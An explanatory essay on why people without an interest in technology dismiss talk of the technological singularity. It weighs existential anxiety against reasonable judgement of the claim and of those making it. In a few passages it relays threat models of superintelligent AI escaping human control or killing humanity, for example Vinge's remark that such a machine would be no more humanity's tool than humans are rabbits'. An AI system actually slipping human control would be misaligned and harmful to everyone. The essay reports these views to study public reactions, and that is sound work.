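# How people without an interest in technology respond to talk of the technological singularity, and whether existential anxiety explains it

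## What is being claimed, and the ways people respond

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Most people who expect it think it will come through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If they are right, hardly anything else in the news matters as much. Yet when someone raises the subject with a non-specialist, meaning a person who neither works on AI nor follows it out of interest, the listener may laugh, change the subject, or agree and carry on as before. One explanation is that the idea stirs fears about death and human significance, and that dismissing it keeps those fears down. Less dramatic causes can produce much the same behaviour.

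### The claim

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine that surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than its makers could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but this did not happen. His argument doesn't explain how anyone would build the first machine, and it works only if each round of redesign is not much harder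 than the one before.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. The physicist John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but he seems to have meant ordinary technical progress speeding up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the word to minds greater than human ones, which he thought could come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He argued for a sudden break by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans outpaced animals, and existing models of the future would be useless.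 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a later date for the singularity and relied more on trends. In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and sets the singularity at 2045. The machine intelligence created in that year, he says, will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expects people and machines to merge, whereas Good pictured a machine separate from people. The book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), uses a parable to explain why hardly anyone would see this coming. Lily pads on a lake double every few days, and the owner thinks it safe to go on holiday while they cover less than 1 percent of the water. After seven doublings there are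 128 times as many, and he comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. Kurzweil believes that technology grows exponentially, as the lily pads do, but that people forecast it with a straight line.

These ideas had a small audience for a long time, including when Vinge was writing about them in 1993. By April 2026 a hostile observer could treat them as a popular belief. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a magazine essay sceptical of technological doom in general, groups the fear that AI will destroy humanity with fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, all of which took hold among the wider public. It treats other exotic ideas, such as that the universe is a computer simulation, as the concern of philosophical futurists. This is one essayist's impression.

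### Good news and bad news

The claim has a hopeful version and a threatening one, and the same author often holds both. On the hopeful side, Kurzweil expects robots the size of blood cells to reverse ageing, and tabletop devices to make almost any product from cheap materials. He expects poverty, pollution and most disease to disappear, and people to live as long as they want, which his opening chapter distinguishes from living forever. I. J. Good was more urgent, and began by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

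In the threatening version of the singularity, everyone might die, or people might live on but no longer count for much. Vinge named extinction as a possibility but added that it might not be the scariest one. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he asked readers to think about how people treat animals. Kurzweil also acknowledges danger, though his example is a terrorist with an engineered virus.

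Even a good outcome is unsettling when someone thinks it through. Vinge tried to describe the best one he could imagine, in which everyone is treated well and lives a very long time. He reasoned that a mind that stayed the same size would start repeating itself after a few thousand years. To go on living it would have to grow, and once it had grown enough it might feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He concluded that even in the best case, the singularity contradicts "our most deeply held notions of being".

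This matters for the anxiety explanation. If listeners recoil only from danger, then a promise of plenty and long life ought to go down well. If they recoil because the idea disturbs their sense of what a human life is, the promise should meet resistance too. (The test isn't a clean one, since the prospect of living for centuries might also comfort somebody who is afraid of dying.)

### What a speaker meets

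People respond with disbelief, ridicule, polite agreement without follow-up, avoidance, fear and, occasionally, action. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes nearly all of these responses from the point of view of the person raising the subject. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, and its members have had this conversation many times. They say that most people begin with a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after long thought. They recall that people laughed, on camera, the first time anyone raised the risk of extinction at the White House. They think politicians avoid the subject partly for fear of being caught saying something wrong. A surprising number of listeners reply that the end of the world would be no great loss. According to PauseAI, most people who learn about the risk carry on as if they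 had learned nothing. Its writer admits to feeling stressed and anxious while writing the page, and recommends letters, protests and donations.

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil describes a debate about machines that build things molecule by molecule. A Nobel laureate dismissed the safety worries on the grounds that self-replicating devices were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the devices were only about twenty-five years away. The laureate was not a layperson, but this dismissal, unlike the laughter at the White House, came with a reason. Kurzweil attributed the dismissal to a mistake about growth rates, not to fear.

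Reports like these come from advocates and are not a representative sample of how people respond. An advocate remembers the conversations that went badly and has some motive for blaming the listener. The speaker observes only a laugh or a "no", and calling it "denial" assumes a reason for it. Silence is also hard to interpret. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit to being worried. Some people who say nothing may be more worried than the people who argue.

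Unease does not always lead to dismissal, either. Kurzweil and Vinge both found the idea of the singularity disturbing but continued to believe it. Kurzweil wrote that it took him forty years to see what was in front of him and that he was still not entirely comfortable with all of its consequences. Vinge wrote that he would sometimes rather look at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

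### Future Shock Levels

Advocates noticed early that the same idea could bore one audience and alarm another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known voices on extinction risk from AI, turned this observation into a scale. In an early version, posted during a mailing-list argument about the American politician Newt Gingrich's resignation, he ranked people by the ideas they could contemplate "without flinching" (Yudkowsky, 1998, *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down*). He gave the scale its own web page, *Future Shock Levels*, in 1999. The name comes from "future shock", Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress of too much change in too short a time.

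| Level | Ideas the person can take calmly | Typical audience, in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virtual reality, the technology in *Wired* magazine | Technology enthusiasts |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | The average science-fiction fan |
| 3 | AI equal to humans, nanotechnology, copying a mind into a computer | The average Extropian (a member of an early movement for overcoming human limits through technology) |
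| 4 | The singularity, intelligence far beyond the human | People devoted to bringing the singularity about |

Yudkowsky placed the United States Congress at Level 0, the lowest level. His working rule was that nobody can introduce a listener to an idea more than one level above the listener's own. Someone still nervous about virtual reality might cope with a talk on medical immortality but not with one on copying minds. He added that such a person might well believe the speaker but would still be frightened. A little over a year later, in *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*, Yudkowsky (2000) advised fellow advocates to give an audience enough future shock to feel it, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night".

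The scale measured composure, not knowledge or belief, and its author had to keep repeating this. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* (2000), he complained that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people, when he had meant what they could accept calmly. A commenter in the later forum discussion *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* compared the process to standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month, where the fear fades but the person's beliefs about cliffs stay the same.

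Yudkowsky offered the scale as a rule of thumb, without measurements. The Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes emerging technologies, publicised it in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* and told readers they could find their own place on it because lower levels would seem boring and higher ones would look "flaky". But "flaky" describes a claim's credibility, so a person who finds Level 4 flaky may be shocked or may simply think it is wrong. The scale cannot distinguish these responses, which limits its use in judging whether existential anxiety explains them.

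### What existential anxiety is

Existential anxiety is unease about death, meaninglessness or one's place in the world, rather than fear of a particular danger. The distinction comes from the theologian Paul Tillich, who argued in *The Courage to Be* (1952) that fear has a definite object, which a person can face, analyse or attack, while anxiety has none, because it comes from the awareness that one might not exist at all. Tillich described three forms: anxiety about fate and death, about emptiness and meaninglessness, and about guilt and condemnation. In *Existential Psychotherapy* (1980), the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom gave therapists a similar list of what he thought every human being has to deal with: death, freedom, isolation and meaninglessness. By freedom he meant the unwelcome discovery that there is no outside plan for how to live.

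The singularity relates to several items on both lists, so people understandably suspect a connection. Existential anxiety is different from existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. That risk, if it exists, is a fact about the world, and a person can estimate it calmly. Conversely, someone who feels perfectly safe from machines may still feel hollow on finding that a machine writes better poems.

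Fear of losing a job has an object (the job, the rent), so by Tillich's test it is ordinary fear rather than existential anxiety. The two overlap, since many people get part of their sense of purpose from work, and a survey answer about "AI anxiety" could come from either. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs on the way to the singularity, so a listener may hear a talk about the end of the human era as a warning about wages.

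### Belief, worry, priority and action

A speaker who complains that people "don't take it seriously" may mean any of four things. People may not believe the claim. They may believe it without being worried, as a hopeful reader of Kurzweil would. They may be worried but give it much lower priority than the cost of housing. Or they may give it high priority and still do nothing, perhaps because there is nothing useful they can do.

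People can also give an AI catastrophe high priority without strongly believing it will happen. PauseAI argues that a 1 percent chance that all 8 billion people die should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million. Few people set their priorities by multiplying probabilities by deaths, though, so a listener who accepts the 1 percent figure and changes the subject hasn't necessarily denied anything. Similarly, a poll that found widespread worry would not show whether people give the subject much priority, let alone whether they act on it.

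There are three competing explanations for why people dismiss the singularity. The anxiety explanation, which draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, is that the idea stirs existential anxiety and dismissing it keeps the anxiety down. The judgement explanation is that people reasonably find the claim unconvincing, given what they know about it and about those who make it. The remoteness explanation is that they have no strong feeling or opinion about the singularity because it is too far from daily life to hold their attention. The first two mainly explain why people doubt the claim, while the third explains why they give it little priority, so someone who readily agrees that AI could end humanity and then never thinks about it again fits the third best.

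## The view that dismissal is a defence against existential anxiety

The futurist David Wood sets out the anxiety explanation in Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, a chapter on why so few people take the idea seriously. He partly blames enthusiasts who hype the singularity, insist on exact dates or play down the risks, because critics then treat these mistakes as a reason to ignore the whole subject. But he thinks at least some critics also have an emotional motive, which he explains using Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973).

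### From Becker to the singularity

Becker argued that people know they will die and could not function if they thought about it all the time. He thought they keep the fear down largely by taking part in something that will outlast them. In *Ernest Becker's Psychology of Religion Forty Years On* (2014), the psychologist Jonathan Jong calls these efforts "immortality projects". Becker's examples include a temple, a skyscraper and a family that spans three generations. Religions can promise literal immortality, while most other projects offer only symbolic immortality. Jong stresses that Becker didn't separate the fear of death from the fear of meaninglessness. In Becker's view, people dread dying without having counted for anything.

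Wood extends this from the death of a person to the extinction of humanity, or to its demotion to "secondary or minor importance". He gives no detailed argument for this, but Becker's theory suggests one. Immortality projects survive an ordinary death, so a dying novelist can take comfort in future readers. Extinction would leave no readers, and if machines wrote far better novels, the readers might survive but have little reason to read the novelist's book.

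According to Wood, anxious critics want to say that it is all nonsense and change the subject. He thinks they look kindly on any argument that lets them do so, such as:

- The whole field of AI is over-hyped, not just particular products.
- AI is like any other technology, and people will adapt to it without much change to their condition.
- Humanity has already been through several singularities (speech, writing, printing, the steam engine) and survived them all.
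- Controlling an AI will be easy, because somebody can pull out the power cord.

Wood considers all of these arguments flawed, though he says their strengths are worth examining too. They also fit together badly, since someone who believes that AI is mostly hype has little need to argue that it could be unplugged. If a listener switches arguments whenever one runs into trouble and never becomes less sure, they probably started with the conclusion. That would be some evidence of a motive, but it wouldn't show that the motive is fear, since people defend their football team in the same way. A calm person could also find any one of these arguments convincing.

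### Denial as a stage of grief

Other writers use the language of grief. In *On Death and Dying* (1969), the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Nikola Danaylov applied them to the singularity in *Elisabeth Kübler-Ross’ Five Stages of the Singularity* (2011). In his version, a person in denial thinks the singularity is no big deal or will never happen, while a person who reaches acceptance decides it is "cool" and looks forward to living forever. This scheme assumes that the singularity is coming, because people don't need to accept a loss that won't happen.

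Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs Unanimous AI, made a similar claim in late 2025. In *The rise of AI denialism*, an essay for Big Think, he asked why the public had come to believe that AI was stalling, that its output was "slop" and that the boom was a bubble. His answer was that society was entering the first stage of grief over the possibility that humans "may soon lose cognitive supremacy". In VentureBeat, he called the bubble story "a societal defense mechanism". He pointed out that AI was far more capable than most computer scientists had expected five years earlier, and that companies were investing more in it. He also complained that critics kept declaring, with little evidence, that creativity and emotional intelligence were out of reach for machines.

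All this helps to show that the public was wrong about AI, but not that people were grieving. Rosenberg was right that AI would not stall in the following year. But people make bad forecasts for many reasons besides fear, and he offered no evidence about what the doubters felt. Many of them were also judging the chatbots of 2025 and may never have thought about the singularity.

Critics soon objected to Rosenberg's vocabulary. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, replied that opponents of AI are rejecting its promoters' premises, not hiding from them. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, argued in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) that Rosenberg had confused "denialism", the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming proof, with "denial", a psychological response to discomfort. Stevens also noted that Rosenberg named no denialist, and said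 that the label prejudices readers against critics before anyone has answered them. The distinction matters even more for the singularity, because capable chatbots already exist, but the arrival of superintelligence is a forecast, which a person can doubt without denying any facts.

PauseAI has a kinder and more detailed account. It thinks warnings about extinction clash with beliefs most people hold, for instance that technology is easy to control, that clever people are in charge and that their children will grow old. The clash is uncomfortable (psychologists call this cognitive dissonance), so people look for another reason why scientists would issue such warnings, such as that technology companies are paying them or that they belong to a cult. PauseAI concedes that these theories fit some of the facts, since companies do lie and people who work on AI safety use a lot of jargon, but it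 thinks the theories appeal mainly because they are comforting. It asks campaigners to be patient with people who respond this way, because they aren't doing it on purpose.

PauseAI also observes that superintelligence triggers none of the fears people have evolved, such as the fear of heights or of large animals with sharp teeth. If fear of AI comes as late as PauseAI believes, a person who laughs within ten seconds may have no fear to defend against. Becker's followers could reply that the defence works below awareness, so the laugh comes before any fear can surface. If so, asking the person how they feel won't settle whether the laugh was a defence.

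The most useful testimony comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, who believes he avoided facing the danger himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading an early copy of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood Russell's arguments but didn't absorb what they meant for him emotionally, and he carried on "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He writes that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments, and that on some days he wishes he still could.

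Bengio's case is good evidence that the defence can happen, but weaker evidence about non-specialists. He was protecting his belief that his life's work in AI did good, and a bus driver has no such belief to protect. Bengio also had ordinary reasons for doubt, because the systems in his laboratory were so poor that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He changed his mind because a machine performed better than he had expected, which would also change the mind of someone who had simply misjudged the evidence.

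### How the defence would work

Put together, these accounts imply a sequence of five steps, and the sequence can break at any of them.

1. The listener understands the claim. Many won't. Someone who takes "AI will surpass us" to mean a better phone assistant, or the plot of a film, has heard nothing very disturbing.
2. The listener sees a threat to their life or their significance. They may instead hear a promise of cures and long life, assume that it all concerns other people in another century, or not much mind the world ending.
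3. Anxiety rises. A person can recognise a threat without feeling it, as smokers often do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes, write that people struggle to believe in an "unthinkable" disaster even as their ship takes on water. Disbelief of this kind doesn't require fear.
4. The listener finds a reason to reject the claim, or leaves the subject. Anxious people also do other things. Some read everything they can find, and a few change careers.
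5. Anxiety falls. If it doesn't, the dismissal has failed as a defence, though a person might keep trying.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x risks from AGI*, illustrates most of the sequence with an invented scientist, Joep, who learned as a child to cope with pain by denying it. When a journalist asks him about extinction, he becomes annoyed and says that only fear-mongering Luddites believe in it. Afterwards he is still angry and going over his arguments in his head, so the last step of the sequence seems to have failed. In the post's other four stories, characters dismiss the risk because of their careers, because respected colleagues seem confident, because they can't picture the disaster, or because the people warning about it seem hysterical. One commenter had found the arguments for doom convincing but couldn't accept the conclusion because it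 "just sounded silly".

The sequence also leaves out people who believe the claim and do nothing about it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, calls attempts to play down AI "little more than cope", but admits that he finds it hard to act on his own view of its importance. He says this is because he isn't a programmer and doesn't know the right people to talk to. He may also be hiding a fear from himself, but the reasons he gives are enough to explain his inaction.

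### Death, uniqueness, purpose and the soul

"Existential anxiety" covers several threats, and each should trouble different people.

| Threat | What sets it off | Who should dismiss the claim most | What should calm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | The prospect of extinction | People who are most afraid of dying | A believable plan for keeping AI safe |
| Loss of human uniqueness | A machine that equals the human mind, even a friendly one | People who set humans far apart from animals and machines | An important ability that machines will always lack |
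| Loss of purpose | Machines that do a person's work better | People who have built their identity on a skill | A role that still needs a human |
| Conflict with belief in a soul | The idea that a mind could run on hardware | Religious believers, and perhaps people who grew up among them | A way to accept intelligent machines and keep the soul |

Machines can threaten people's sense that humans are unique even if they pose no danger. PauseAI compares this threat to the shock of Darwin's theory, and adds that many people never wanted to believe a machine could make art or beat them at chess. Wood thinks critics want to hear that the mind is more than computation, partly because a mind that is more than the brain might survive the brain's death. He suspects this hope affects people who declare no religion but inherited the hope from a faith they or their community once held.

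Religious listeners are a difficult test case for this view. Someone who expects an afterlife has less reason to fear death, and so less need to dismiss talk of extinction, but may have more reason to reject the idea of a thinking machine. If a survey found that religious people were especially dismissive, it would not show that they feared death, because they might just be applying what they already believe about minds.

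Alex Sarkissian (2026), in *What AI Has To Do With Death*, gives an example of lost purpose. After ChatGPT scored gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Dave White wrote that it felt like "a kind of dying" for someone whose identity rested on being good at maths. He distinguished grief for relevance from grief for life. The result hurt White because he accepted it, so his reaction is not an example of dismissal.

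### An explanation that fits every reaction

Death anxiety can explain belief in the singularity as easily as disbelief. In *Welcome To the Machine*, written for the Ernest Becker Foundation, Bill Bornschein (2011) described seeing two magazines side by side in a bookshop. *Time* celebrated the singularity as the year "man becomes immortal", and *The Atlantic* explained why machines would never beat the human mind. Bornschein thought the *Atlantic* article was full of anxiety. But a promise to abolish death is a clear example of what Becker called an immortality project, so a follower of Becker could attribute both articles to the same fear. Sarkissian, a Buddhist chaplain, sees denial of death among the technology billionaires who fund both AI and research into longer life. He doesn't say this of everyone, and thinks public concern about extinction is more than unconscious death anxiety.

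The philosopher Benjamin Bratton, in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, interprets most responses to AI, not only dismissal, as grief. He regards AI as a "Copernican Trauma", after Freud's term for discoveries that push humans out of the centre of things. In his account, people who call AI hype or "glorified autocomplete" are in denial, those who want to resist it are angry, those who want to regulate it are bargaining, and those who expect extinction are depressed. He counts even people who calmly accept AI as inevitable as grieving. The main exception is his own outlook, which he calls "Non-Grief".

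Bratton says that his scheme is "not a psychological diagnosis", and he grants that doubt is a sensible first response to anything that seems unprecedented. He also credits critics with helping to improve AI by refuting earlier approaches. Several of the deniers he describes have motives other than grief, such as hostility to capitalism or reluctance to admit that they backed the wrong technology. His stages may be useful for sorting opinions, but they give little support to the claim that anxiety causes those opinions.

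If every response is treated as a sign of anxiety, no response can count as evidence against the anxiety view. Stevens's objection to Rosenberg shows how this could lead a reader to miss a valid point. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, and the site asks readers for donations in the name of "human exceptionalism". Someone who holds the anxiety view might say that Stevens objects because AI threatens what he holds dear. That might be true, but his point about the two meanings of "denial" would still be correct.

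The anxiety explanation also has no bearing on whether the singularity will happen, since every sceptic could be terrified and still be right. Wood recognises this and says that the case for the singularity has to stand up rationally, and that winning arguments by emotional appeal is often dangerous. Believers have motives too. Bratton suggests that talk of doom attracts people in the AI industry because it makes them very important, but this doesn't make doom any less likely.

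### What would count against it

The anxiety explanation is testable only if its proponents state its predictions in advance. It implies at least that anxiety comes before dismissal, that the most anxious people are the most dismissive, and that reassurance reduces dismissal.

For the first of these, researchers would need to measure anxiety after people hear the claim and before they respond to it. Finding that dismissive people were tense at the end of a conversation would not be enough, since an argument can upset anybody. Researchers could also raise anxiety deliberately and see whether dismissal follows, roughly as terror management experimenters do when they remind people of death.

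It is hard to test whether the most anxious people dismiss the singularity most, because dismissal, if it works, should calm them. A simple survey might find that the people who dismiss it most thoroughly are the least anxious. Jong met the same problem with religion, because it isn't obvious how Becker's theory implies faith and the fear of death should be related. A 1994 review of 137 studies found that religious people were less afraid of death in more than half of them and more afraid in about a tenth. The rest were unclear or found no relationship. Jong and two colleagues suggested that fear draws non-religious people towards belief, while firm belief calms those who already have it. They found this pattern in a sample of about 150 people.

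Something similar could be true of dismissal, but an explanation that allows for both calm and anxious dismissers risks fitting any evidence. Researchers could test it by measuring people's general tendency to existential anxiety before anyone mentions AI, and then seeing who dismisses the claim. If the more anxious people take the claim more seriously than the others do, that would count against the theory.

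Offering reassurance is the best chance of telling whether people dismiss the singularity out of anxiety or because they judge it unlikely. Wood believes that many people put the subject out of their minds because they see no way to avoid catastrophe, and that a credible, positive vision would restore their courage. Suppose that two groups hear the same argument that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years, and one group also hears a convincing plan for making it safe. Because the plan is not evidence about the date, people who judge the forecast on its merits should find it about equally likely in both groups, whereas people who reject it out of fear should find it easier to believe if they have heard the plan. The experimenters would have to ask about the forecast itself, because greater willingness to talk might only mean that the subject had become more pleasant. They would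 also have to choose the reassurance carefully, since telling people that "the experts have it in hand" gives them an excuse to stop thinking about it.

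## The view that dismissal is a reasonable judgement of the claim and those who make it

People can dismiss the singularity without being frightened by it. According to the judgement explanation, they dismiss it because they can't check the claim, they have heard many like it, and those making it may profit from persuading them. Some people also reject the premise on political or moral grounds, whatever its probability.

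### Waiting for other people to act

In May 2025 Nate Soares announced the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. In the comments, readers discussed how to recommend it to ordinary friends. One said that friends who hear the case often say "That's neat" and ask about the weather. The commenter found this odd, because a person who thought the case was nonsense ought to object.

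Another commenter replied that the friend was probably right. The commenter argued that everyone keeps hearing claims that would change their life if true, such as conspiracy theories, get-rich-quick schemes and alternative medicine, and few people have the time or skill to evaluate them. So people remember and discuss such claims, but don't feel anything about them or act on them until others around them do. This is social proof, the use of other people's behaviour as evidence of what to believe or do. The commenter thought it might be best to leave the friend's detachment alone, since it could end by itself once the friend's own friends were voting or protesting.

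A third participant's father had stayed fairly calm on hearing that his child expected nobody to survive the next couple of decades. He was far more horrified to learn that the same child wasn't saving for retirement. Anyone can say that the world is ending, but giving up a pension shows that the speaker means it. (The father may also have been picturing his child's poverty in old age, in which case he still didn't believe the forecast.)

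The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this detachment more fully in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he found Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle mainly by reading other cranks, who argued almost as well for theories that couldn't all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors. If somebody now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind.

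Alexander justifies this with Bayes's rule. Under the rule, a person who hears an argument for a claim should multiply their earlier odds by the chance of hearing such a convincing argument if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. If false claims sound as convincing as true ones, this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave the singularity odds of 1 to 50 before a convincing talk should still give it 1 to 50 afterwards.

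On this view, some behaviour that looks like fear is a refusal to be argued into strange beliefs. Alexander thinks he could argue an average uneducated person into a corner on most topics, but that the person would probably tell him to shut up because they didn't want to talk about it. An onlooker might call that denial, but he thinks such people are right never to let anyone talk them into a belief that sounds "weird", because otherwise any politician or swindler could convince them of anything.

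But Alexander also relies on recognised experts, and here the comparison with Velikovsky is weaker. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers don't agree that the danger is imaginary. *Beyond fire alarms*, a LessWrong post, mentions surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at about 5 percent. A listener who knows this can't cite the experts as a reason to ignore the subject. Alexander also admits that his rule has a drawback. People who never learn this kind of helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

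The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people are especially stubborn when they get a lot of information from unclear sources and can't argue with the person trying to persuade them. If so, a conversation with a friend should be more persuasive than a headline, because the listener can ask questions.

Waiting for others to act fails when they are waiting too. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students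 were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to panic, and he argues that no event in AI will do the same.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, questioned this argument. She pointed out that people came to worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons without any single moment that made worrying acceptable. If she is right, social proof can build gradually for AI too, and a person who waits for it won't necessarily wait forever.

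### Ten alarms, one of them true

Suppose a listener hears ten equally alarming claims and knows that exactly one is true, but can't tell which. A precaution against each claim costs $500 and works perfectly. If the true claim would cost an unprotected person $3,000, ignoring all ten costs $3,000 and acting on all ten costs $5,000. It is sensible to ignore them all, even though one is true. Acting on only a few doesn't help, because each $500 precaution has a one in ten chance of saving $3,000 and so is worth only $300.

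If the true claim would cost $50,000, each precaution is worth $5,000 and the listener should buy all ten. The answer also changes if the listener can check the claims. Finding the true one by checking them one at a time takes 5.4 checks on average, and the listener can then buy a single precaution.

| Loss from the true claim | Cost of one check | Ignore all ten | Act on all ten | Check, then act on one | Cheapest |
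|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | No check exists | $3,000 | $5,000 | – | Ignore |
| $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $5,900 | Ignore |
| $3,000 | $20 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $608 | Check |
| $50,000 | No check exists | $50,000 | $5,000 | – | Act on all |

With $3,000 at stake, checking is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about $460. For most people, checking a claim about the singularity would take time worth far more than that. They would have to learn a good deal about AI, and they might still not know whether the claim was true.

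Extinction is much worse than losing $50,000, so even a small chance of it seems to require everyone to act at once. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, an essay from around the start of 2020, calls this a revival of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God. The comparison is a good objection when the probability is tiny, because anybody could then win the argument by inventing a bigger disaster. It is much weaker when the probability is 5 or 10 percent, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

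The example also assumes that a precaution exists. No $500 purchase will protect a household from superintelligence, and one letter to a politician hardly changes the risk. A person may therefore reasonably do nothing about a danger that a government would be foolish to ignore. Society can also pay a few people to investigate each claim and report back, much as institutes review thousands of unreliable medical studies for busy doctors. Everyone else then only has to decide whether to trust the investigators, based partly on their record and partly on what they stand to gain.

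### Missed dates and prophecy

People who predict thinking machines have a poor record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010.

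Recent forecasts have gone wrong too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged the outcomes of five well-known predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. Bolt (2026) used that mistake to argue against "doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall in a month when warnings of extinction were widely reported.

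Neither collection is a fair sample, because an archive of incorrect predictions leaves out the correct ones by design and the Ledger consists of the loudest. A prediction can also miss its date and still be right about what will happen. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took until 1997. A sceptic would have been right to ignore the date but wrong to conclude that no computer would ever win.

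Other critics compare the singularity to religion. Current Affairs complains that the singularity's prophets offer only rapture or ruin, and that their argument starts out rational but ends in faith. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do everything a human mind can, calling it a dream "unmoored from reality". HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes the anthropologist of religion Jeremy Cohen, who sees magical thinking in how people imagine AGI. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that this apocalypse is no different from earlier ones. Thelot concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

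Someone who has lived through several predicted ends of the world has good reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that the next prediction is right. But a warning that resembles a myth can still describe a real danger. Nuclear war, for example, would end the world in fire, as some myths predict, and the missiles to fight one already exist. Thelot's argument applies the anxiety explanation to believers, and it likewise doesn't establish whether their warnings are true.

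Current Affairs also supported its case by citing Yoshua Bengio as a leading researcher who thought superintelligence was of minimal concern. Readers who dismissed the subject on his authority in 2020 were being reasonable, but Bengio has since changed his mind, so they can no longer rely on his view.

### Messengers with something to gain

AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the technology. According to Axios' September 2026 column *Behind the Curtain*, critics see this as hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of calling AI dangerous in order to block free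 open-source rivals.

A listener doesn't need to know the speaker's real motive, because a warning is evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if it were false. A chief executive who gains by sounding alarmed, either because investors are impressed or because new rules burden competitors, might give the same warning whether or not it was true, in which case Alexander's ratio is again close to 1.

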